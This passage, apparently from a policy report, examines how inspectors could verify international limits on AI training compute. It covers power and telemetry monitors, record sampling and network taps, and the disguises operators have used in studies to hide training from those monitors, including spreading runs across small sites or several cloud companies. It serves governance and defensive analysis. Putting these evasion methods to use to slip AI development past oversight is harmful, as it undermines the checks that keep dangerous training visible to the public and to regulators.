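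Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. These differences can grow over many training steps. Inspectors need either software that always calculates in the same order or a tolerance for the differences, but a wide tolerance makes it easier to pass off a false transcript. Shavit listed this kind of check among the technical problems that researchers still had to solve.

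### How many records to check

The formula used earlier for missing chips also applies to records. If a violation affects a share v of the records, n random checks find at least one trace of it with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n. A 95% chance of catching it therefore takes about 3/v checks, or 300 if the violation affects 1% of records. At the data centre with 20,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 4% of a year's chip time, so 75 checks would be enough. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.4% and require 750.

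The number of checks an inspector needs to catch a run hardly depends on the total number of records. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 0.036% of a year's time on the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. If every chip kept records, about 8,300 checks a year would have a 95% chance of catching that run.

The formula assumes a great deal about the records:

- The violation has to leave records. If half of them are missing, 300 checks catch the 1% violation only 78% of the time. If all of them are missing, checking more records does not help.
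- Nobody can change a record after learning that inspectors will read it.
- Every check recognises a bad record. If checks do so 80% of the time, the chance of catching the violation falls from 95% to 91%.
- The sample covers the whole site. If inspectors take all 300 records from ten racks of chips, and the violation is confined to 1% of the racks, they have less than a 10% chance of having chosen an affected rack.

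### Six layers of verification

Shavit's scheme depends heavily on firmware that the operator cannot alter. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues looked for approaches that would not all fail together. They considered rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that the resulting model has the required properties, and that no undeclared work took place on known chips or at hidden sites.

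Baker and colleagues proposed six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Whom inspectors must trust | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for later analysis | Chip designers, factories and suppliers | Some security features, such as checks on a chip's software | Thoroughly vetted designs, and a way to confirm that finished chips match them |
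| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared job | Builders of the taps and of the computers that analyse the data | Perhaps some suitable equipment | Vetted taps, analysis software and trusted computers |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power or other signals, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Whoever builds and guards the sensors and computers | Power meters and laboratory trials | Tamper-proof enclosures and trials at full scale |
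| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The informants | Similar programmes in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a loyal workforce |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | The staff, or the inspectors' ability to spot lies | Ordinary interviews | Reliable lie detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | The state's own agencies | Intelligence agencies | Evidence that other countries can check |

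Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. They based this assessment on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and did not test the layers.

They describe the layers as largely independent. But network taps and physical sensors both rely on trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so a security failure in those computers could weaken both layers at once.

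### Making the work add up

Repeating declared work can show that it happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. Compute accounting is meant to detect other work by comparing the declared work with the amount the chips could have done. In 30 days, 20,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the operator declares jobs that add up to 1.5 × 10^25, inspectors should ask about the other 6 × 10^24. The chips may have been idle or doing undeclared work.

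The result depends on how well inspectors know the chips' real speed. If they cannot tell whether the chips ran at 40% or 50% of peak, their estimate of the computation performed could be off by 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month. Over two months, that is enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Inspectors can also estimate total computation from electricity use, because every operation takes energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible. The estimate is difficult mainly because the energy per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the paper reports 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for one common type of arithmetic. Inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could explain, including the highest.

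Hidden work is limited both by the energy that inspectors cannot account for and by the capacity that declared work leaves free. As a share of the machine's capacity for declared work, the most that could be hidden is

β = min[ (h(r₁ − r₀) + e) / r, (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the share of capacity that declared work uses; r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation; e is the uncertainty in the chip's background power, divided by the chip's capacity; r is the smallest energy a hidden operation could take; and γ is the top speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones.

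With the A100 measurements, β is 1.16 in the worst case, so a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's declared capacity. That figure assumes every quantity takes its worst value at once, which may not be possible in practice. In a laboratory trial, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the energy use of a run that did only the declared work. On 10,000 A100s, that would be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 30 days.

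More information reduces the limit. If inspectors repeat the declared work on their own chips, measure its energy use, and know the clock speed of the operator's chips, β falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 if they can also assume that any hidden work resembles two AI computations that the researchers measured, and that the chips' background power stays within a narrower range. But inspectors currently have no reliable way to check the clock speed, and without it β stays at about 1. All these figures come from one model of chip.

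*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, proposes using proof of work or proof of memory to account for more than 95% of a site's computation. In a proof of work, chips perform calculations whose results are hard to produce but easy to check, which shows that the chips were busy. At the 20,000-chip site, the remaining 5% would equal 1,000 chips, which would need about 289 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has shown that the 95% target is achievable in a working data centre.

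### The rhythm of training

Power readings may be more useful for showing what kind of work chips are doing. When many chips train a model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. A meter on the building's power supply may detect this rhythm. Answering users' requests usually produces a less regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a sonar method that tracks a rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on five-minute power traces from simulated data centres. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of traces that contained no training. It needs a power meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second,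 detection fell to 33%.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute trace, an innocent site would cause about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore also combined a whole day's readings into one test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day. An authority watching 1,000 innocent sites would have to investigate about one false alarm a day.

They also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, most of which failed. The most successful disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute traces, but the day-long test still detected 87% of the runs that used it. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another version required 267% more, and the test detected every run that used it within six hours. With 93% more compute, the 145-day run in the earlier example would take about 280 days on the same chips, giving inspectors more time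 to find it by other means.

Of the 200 simulated runs that used the most successful disguise, 25 would have escaped this test no matter how long the meter ran. The cost estimates are uncertain because they come from a model with only 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

A bigger limitation is that all the power traces were simulated. The training simulation used published measurements, but the researchers made their own model of ordinary service and did not check it against a real data centre. Some innocent work, such as processing large batches of requests offline, also produces a regular rhythm, as do some chips' own power controls. An authority would have to measure the false-alarm rate at each site.

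### Measurements close to the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models or did other work, such as scientific calculations. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

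They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, testing the software each time on a disguise it had not seen. It caught at least 99% of training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects when training updates the weights raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would lengthen a 145-day run to about 200 to 470 days.

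The operator cannot falsify these readings with software, because the probe belongs to the inspectors. But somebody has to install the probe and protect it from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

Nvidia chips also already provide readings of their own operation, including power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The paper's software identified training with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. If the same rate applied to 20,000 chips that were only running finished models, the software would wrongly flag about 600 of them at any moment.

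Rahman and Tajdari then improved the disguises and the detector over five rounds. In the last round, the people designing the disguises could study how the detector worked. The improved detector caught 43% to 87% of training hidden by disguises from that round that it had not seen. Once its training data included examples of a disguise, it caught every case of that disguise. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training when several chips worked together, which matters because frontier models train on thousands of chips.

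These figures hold only if nobody can forge the readings. A cloud company can use the method on its customers today because it controls the machines. An inspector checking the cloud company itself lacks that control. Rahman and Tajdari list three things the inspector would need: a tamper-resistant way to read the measurements, a signature proving that they come from the right chip, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

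### Recognising the declared work

Detectors that look for training may miss training disguised in a way nobody anticipated. Inspectors can instead record what the declared work looks like and investigate anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this in November with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The software learned only from the declared work, during which the chip ran a small language model or stood idle. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within that work, typically within three seconds.

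During 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm. At that rate, probes on 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so an inspectorate would have to monitor a sample or combine the signals. The rate could be much higher when chips are busy, because the test chip was busy for only half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm in that half hour, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour per chip.

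The method also depends on a trustworthy reference recording. In one test, the reference left out a declared type of work, and the monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the chip did that work. Inspectors would quickly notice such a fault. A reference contaminated with forbidden work is more dangerous, because the monitor can then silently miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and make it over several sessions. With a reference from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

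Inspectors can also test the monitor by running training themselves and checking whether it raises an alarm, much as a developer can plant violations to measure its own monitors. The training has to be hard to recognise, because a faulty monitor may still catch obvious training.

All these power and telemetry studies also have a gap around reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks. This training can use much of its compute to generate the attempts, which is inference, so inspectors who look only for the usual pattern of training could mistake it for ordinary use of a finished model. The measures in the Alignment Forum essay target this kind of training.

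### Network taps and trusted machines

The data that chips exchange reveals more about their work than electricity use does. A large model is spread across many chips, which constantly send each other intermediate results. A network tap, a device on the connection between chips, copies this traffic so that inspectors can check whether it fits the declared job.

Inspectors can make the check by repeating a small sample of the work. Suppose the operator declares that a group of chips spent Tuesday answering requests with an approved model. Inspectors choose a few moments at random, run the recorded inputs through the approved model on a trusted computer, and compare the results with what the tap recorded. A mismatch may mean that the chips ran a different model or did additional work. The random-check formula also applies, but only to traffic that passes through a tap.

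The operator has to trust that the taps and the computer will not leak its secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that the operator has not tampered with either. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest devices that both sides have examined and small groups of computers that both sides can guard. Both sides still need to develop or identify suitable taps and build the computers, and researchers need a way to show from the traffic that the chips did only the declared work. Engineers could add some taps to existing machines, but the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

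A dishonest operator might also try to send information out through the outputs. The Alignment Forum essay says that recomputing outputs could reduce the capacity of such hidden channels to below 0.01%. It estimates that this alone would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and that developing algorithms to get around it would take at least a year, though it calls the one-year figure a guess.

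### Chips that keep their own records

Built-in monitoring could give inspectors the most detailed view of what a chip does. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing it, and can produce a signed statement of which software is running. Companies use these features to guard against hackers, and inspectors could use them to obtain usage records that the operator cannot change.

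An ordinary customer can rely on the chip's manufacturer for this protection, but a rival state may suspect the manufacturer of leaving a hidden way in. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. They also warn that states may have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Replacing them would be slow and expensive because millions of AI chips are already in use.

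Location verification can only report that a stolen chip is missing, but a chip could also enforce a rule itself. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2025 proposal by James Petrie for licences that a chip's firmware would check without an internet connection. Without a valid licence, the chip would stop working or run more slowly. If each licence lasted 30 days, a stolen chip would be useful for a month at most, even if nobody knew where it was.

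Whoever holds the licence key could shut down a competitor's data centre, and a thief who stole the key could license any number of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects operators from abuse, but it could also let one party block a justified shutdown.

### Checks that keep secrets

The operator does not always have to show inspectors its model. A fingerprint of the weights can show, without revealing them, that inspectors are testing the same ones that were on the chip. Power readings contain no text or weights, although detailed physical measurements can sometimes reveal a model's design. A trusted computer can examine confidential files and report only whether they match the declaration.

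A zero-knowledge proof goes further by proving mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove that a certain model produced a certain answer while keeping the model secret. However, in their study of hidden computation, Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass some of these checks with little computation. Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared work took place. Inspectors would still need compute accounting or physical measurements to see whether the chips had done anything else.

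These methods reduce how much an operator has to disclose, and disclosure is one of the main reasons states resist inspections. They also make errors harder to investigate, because if a trusted computer reports only "no match", neither side may know why.

### Faults and cheating

A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a chip error, a clerk entering the wrong job, or an engineer running an urgent repair program without declaring it. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. He recommends treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to investigate rather than a finding of guilt.

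Suppose faults cause 1% of honest records to fail a check. An inspector who makes 300 checks at an honest site would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. That is the same as the chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of the records, so a single mismatch would be almost no evidence of a violation.

Inspectors could count mismatches instead. On average, they would find three at the honest site and six at a site with the same fault rate and a 1% violation. If they investigated every site with six or more, they would investigate about 8% of honest sites and catch only about 55% of violators. With 3,000 checks and a threshold of 45 mismatches, they would investigate fewer than 1% of honest sites and catch about 98% of violators. Reducing the fault rate would also help. At 0.01%, inspectors running 300 checks would find a mismatch at only about 3% of honest sites.

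The pattern of mismatches can suggest their cause. A broken chip tends to produce errors on one machine, which engineers can remove and test. A large undeclared training run needs many connected chips for weeks, so it should leave related mismatches on many machines at the same time. Inspectors can also repeat the check, ask for maintenance records, and compare the time of the mismatch with power readings. If they repeat the work and get the declared result, but power use was unusually high, the chips may also have been doing something else.

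The operator may refuse to explain, or may take so long that the answer no longer matters. An agreement could set a deadline and make missing it a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, and suggest that an AI agreement could do the same. The authority could then act without inspectors having to prove what the chips were computing. But honest operators would need a fair chance to show that a machine had failed, which would be harder if their work was more secret.

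## What happens to monitoring as capable AI gets cheaper to build?

Inspectors cannot check every chip, so most rules use a compute threshold to decide which training runs matter. The threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, does better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, but its developer reported using 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists both figures. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, like the EU's, covers GPT-4 but misses the more capable DeepSeek-V3.

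### How fast the requirement falls

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "compute efficiency gains" for improvements that reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, such as better filtering of training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year, an ability that needs C FLOP today will need C/r^t FLOP after t years. A tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln r years.

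| Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall | What a 10^26 FLOP ability needs after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4× | 1.7 years | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60× | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three of the estimates near the top of the table. Epoch AI found that the requirement halves about every eight months, or 2.8× a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed 4× in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated 3× from what companies charge to run open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Its agreement with the training estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it is based on the price of running models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single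 scale of ability and found rates "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work".

The outlier is MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the smallest training run so far to reach each level of ability, then combines the trends using subjective weights. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of the effect. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

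The high and low figures may both be right about different periods. Suppose the first model with some ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train, but the best methods of the day would have needed only 2 × 10^25. The requirement then falls fivefold as soon as a more efficient developer catches up, and by perhaps 3× a year after that. An authority should expect a steep early drop, but a steady 60× a year is not believable over several years. At that rate, a single H100 could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 in about nine hours by September 2026, and no known model that good was trained with anywhere near so little compute.

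Small developers may also gain less than average from better algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements work much better at large scale. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers' gains look more like those from better hardware. If this is correct, a secret project with few chips will progress more slowly than the table shows, and a cap on compute would also slow the search for better algorithms.

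A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed needs about 290 days to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a site with 1,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time 2.1 years later, and a site with 100 could do so after 4.2 years. Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but not sites of the two smaller sizes.

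An authority can respond by lowering the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^26 has to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to cover the same abilities. Each reduction brings in more developers, many of them harmless, and a legislature that fixed the number in a statute may be slow to change it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

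### Ability that the training total leaves out

A model can also become more capable after its main training run. Reasoning models use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, which often improves the answer. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 if it uses 100 times as much compute per answer. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could produce four of the better answers a second instead of 400 ordinary ones. That would be enough for a small group working on one dangerous project, though too slow for a popular public service.

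Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that if dangerous abilities require a lot of inference, only large clusters can supply it, and authorities may already be watching those. But *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for inference, so a rule that identifies dangerous use by its size will go out of date just as a training threshold does.

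Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, can save developers compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this may keep a capable model below the threshold. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can perform in a month.

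Distillation leaves the authority one advantage, because somebody else has to build the stronger model first and the copier has to send it many questions, which its owner may notice. The owner can't notice them if it has published the weights. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are open to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running them. Their draft agreement would instead limit further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP.

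### Training runs in many pieces

Developers normally put all the chips for a training run in one place because the chips exchange large amounts of data. Newer methods need much less communication, so chips at separate sites can train one model over the internet. Rahman simulated this kind of training to estimate the cost of breaking existing and proposed limits on training compute, using groups of chips each too small to require registration under any proposed rule. In runs of up to two years, a violator would need $1.6 million of hardware to exceed 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

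Spreading out a training run wastes computation, so violators would get less for their money than these figures suggest. Rahman estimates that the $31 million network would produce a model about as good as one an ordinary data centre could train with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that the $3.8 billion network would match an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The larger network would cost more than 120 times as much but provide only 3.3 times the useful compute. Distributed training is therefore a serious threat to a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but a much smaller one to a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

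The largest published distributed run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the estimate for 10^25 FLOP requires extrapolating about twentyfold. Rahman warns that results at large scale could be better or worse for the violator than estimated.

Rahman works at MIRI, and his study exposed a gap in MIRI's draft agreement, which required registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI has since added a limit on the chips' total memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a violator would now very likely be caught. It says the memory limit nearly doubles the violator's costs and requires five times as many sites. Governments would have located most existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few to hide. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report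 the project. A surprise inspection of one site might also expose the rest.

Rahman's full study gives reasons for doubt. It estimates that the memory limit adds about 50% to the cost of a 10^25 run, well short of doubling it, and implies that runs near the lower limits would need far fewer sites than MIRI assumes. Each site adds people who might talk. At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, 0.2% per person per year, a two-year project has an 86% chance of a leak with 500 staff and an 8% chance with 20.

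A state would be harder to catch than a company. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but low against states, whose employees may have no safe way to contact foreign inspectors. He rates a chip registry with location checks as high against companies and medium against states. He rates surprise inspections as medium against both and considers monitoring internet traffic nearly useless. MIRI's case is therefore convincing for a private company attempting a very large training run, and much weaker for a government attempting one just above 10^24.

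Developers can spread a training run across several cloud companies. If ten companies each carry out a tenth of a run of 10^26 operations, each sees only 10^25. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that detection will be difficult unless cloud companies share information. Banks face a similar problem with customers who split a large payment into amounts too small to report, and investigators catch some of them by combining records. Cloud companies may resist sharing records this way because it would show competitors or governments who their customers are.

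### What the proposed agreements would have to watch

Koopmanschap and Barten compared four limits on training runs, taken from the agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Three of these proposals also set a size above which a cluster needs a licence or monitoring. The last column shows how long a cluster of that size, running at 40% of peak speed, would take to reach the training limit.

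| Proposal | Forbidden training run | Run that needs a licence or monitoring | Cluster that needs a licence or monitoring | Time to reach the forbidden amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 5 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not given | Not given | — |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s | 790 years |
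| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | 79 years |

Scher and colleagues expect 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

The bans differ by a factor of 1,000, but all three cluster limits are far below the size that satellites can reliably find. Missing a small cluster does the most harm under the strictest ban, because the cluster can break that ban soonest.

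The strictest proposal would also require the most intrusive checks. Every country would have 120 days to move all clusters larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list.

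Even these checks would work for only a few years if algorithms kept improving, because "eventually, widespread consumer computers would become dangerous". Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could interview them regularly. This would mean monitoring scientists instead of chips, and a state that runs classified AI research may not let foreigners question its staff.

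Slower research would have a side effect on secret projects. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The longest training run worth doing depends on how fast hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending grow. If they grow quickly, a developer that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake one that starts a very long run now. At recent growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. If an agreement cut hardware growth to 6% a year, software growth to 50% and spending growth to 3%, the limit would rise to two years. Hidden chips could then usefully spend five times as long on one model, although investigators would also have longer to find them. Overall the authority would probably gain, because with software growth at 50% a year, the computing needed for a given capability would take 5.7 years to fall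 tenfold, instead of 2.1.

### If ordinary hardware were enough

Barnett thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible in the extreme case where one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. If a model needs 10,000 H100s for 290 days today, training efficiency gains of 3× a year would bring it within reach of a single H100 after 8.4 years, and gains of 6× a year would do so after 5.1 years. Nobody knows whether the trend can continue that far, particularly if many improvements work only at large scale.

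The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what societies could do in such a situation in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagined physicists discovering a way to make a nuclear explosion from common materials such as metal and glass. Some people would want to use it out of hatred, madness or greed, and ordinary policing would be too slow to stop them all.

The argument depends on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in ten million would cause one if they could. If 10,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one would use them is 0.1%. If 100 million people have the means, at least one almost certainly would.

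Bostrom described the present world as having little capacity to prevent crimes or make global decisions, and a wide range of human motives. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing under these conditions, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He did not claim to know this. If he is right, humanity could try to hold back the technology or change people's motives, but he doubted that either would be enough. The remaining options are very effective preventive policing, along with global governance strong enough to stop states from causing or permitting a catastrophe.

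To illustrate what such policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI software would interpret the recordings, and officers would intervene when it found something suspicious. He calculated that if monitoring one person cost $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledged that such a system could support tyranny.

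### The case against watching everyone

Monitoring home computers for dangerous models would invade people's privacy even when the system worked as intended. To find such a model, the authority would have to know what every home computer was doing, so it would also see medical records, lawyers' files and journalists' conversations with their sources. People who know that officials may be listening are also less likely to criticise them.

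Abuse may be an even greater danger. A government that can find every would-be terrorist can also find every dissident, and so can any later government that inherits the equipment. Opponents could not organise in private to remove such a government. A permanent worldwide tyranny might be one of the worst possible disasters, so it is not obvious whether this risk is greater than the catastrophic risk that monitoring is meant to prevent.

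False alarms would also affect many people. Suppose ten people in a country of 100 million adults are planning a catastrophe. A system that detects 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter. For half the people it flags to be plotters, it could wrongly flag only one person in ten million.

Such a system might not even prevent the disaster. If it has a 99% chance of catching each plotter, it has a 90% chance of stopping all of them when there are ten, but only a 37% chance when there are 100. Bostrom's argument requires almost perfect policing, and a government could fall short of that while still doing most of the harm to liberty.

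These objections are much weaker against monitoring large data centres, which affects companies and very few private people. They grow stronger as the threshold for monitoring falls, so people who value privacy have a reason to want dangerous AI to stay expensive. But the research bans that might keep it expensive also restrict freedom.

### Defence and resilience

Governments could also make attacks less harmful. Software companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. Hospitals can stockpile protective equipment, and laboratories can prepare to develop vaccines quickly. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, which requires monitoring a few suppliers rather than everyone with a computer. These measures also help against natural epidemics and ordinary crime.

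Scher and colleagues support defence but think it is not enough. They say some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker however much the defender spends. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers may have powerful AI before every important system has been repaired. They think it is overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would create at least one danger too hard to defend against.

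This reply shows that defence alone could fail, but it doesn't show that universal surveillance would succeed. Imperfect measures can also work together. If defences stop 90% of attacks and investigators independently stop 90% of the rest, only 1% get through, and nobody has to monitor the whole population. That would still be too many if a single successful attack could end civilisation, so the choice depends on how bad the worst attack could be.

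### The leaders stay visible

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for abilities AI already has, but the leading developers keep using more compute to reach new ones. Rahman cites Epoch AI figures showing that each year the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5× and the computing that chips deliver per dollar grows 1.37×. Together, these imply that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.8× a year. Runs of that size need huge data centres, which are the easiest kind to find.

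The growth is uneven. Rahman lists an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is only about three times as much as GPT-4. That would put GPT-5 below California's threshold of 10^26, although the law covers a developer once any of its models crosses it.

If a dangerous ability first appears at a leading company, authorities have some time before hidden projects can reproduce it. When the first model takes C₁ FLOP and the largest run that can stay hidden is C₂, the time is

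W = ln(C₁ / C₂) / ln r

Suppose the first model with a given ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and a hidden site with 1,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 290 days. The authority has 4.2 years before the site can train a model with the same ability if training efficiency improves by 3× a year, 2.6 years at 6×, and 1.1 years at 60×. At 3× a year, each year that passes before the ability first appears adds about 1.4 years to this warning time, because the first training run will be 4.8 times as large.

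Governments could use this time to repair software, prepare vaccines or negotiate limits. But they have it only if the ability first appears at a company they are watching and that company keeps the model secure. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The warning time ends the day someone steals or publishes the weights.

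## Why do rival states resist the monitoring that would reassure them?

A government can order its own companies to open their records, but it needs a rival's consent to put inspectors or meters in the rival's data centres. Both sides could gain from consenting, because if each could see that the other was keeping to a limit, neither would have to pay for a race. Yet states usually refuse, sometimes even when they have nothing to hide.

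In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rival states resist monitoring because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but an inspector who searches a military base for forbidden weapons also sees how to attack it, and the inspector's government may use that knowledge later. Sometimes any monitoring that reveals enough to satisfy the watching state would leave the watched state too vulnerable.

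### Two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build a new weapon while another watches it. A period of secret work, which can be thought of as a year, costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring exposes unfinished work with probability τ. A deal with inspections is possible only if it meets two conditions:

Transparency: δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

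Security: 1 + δA + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here δ is the value of next year relative to this year, and S is what the deal saves the two states compared with punishment. For the watched state, N is the value of a conflict once it has the weapon, P is what it gets if it is caught and punished, and C is what it gets without a deal. A is what the watching state could get from a conflict with a rival it has been inspecting, so A rises as inspections reveal more.

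The left side of the first condition is the reward that a state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The second condition adds up what the two states could get by openly abandoning the deal. If the sum is more than everything at stake, no deal can satisfy both.

Suppose the total at stake is 10 units (δ = 0.9), and an arms race would leave each state with 4 and waste the other 2. A year of secret work uses 0.2 units and has a 30% chance of producing a weapon that raises the watched state's share to 9. The watching state needs at least a 48% chance of detecting that work. If its satellites and spies give it only a 20% chance, it needs inspectors.

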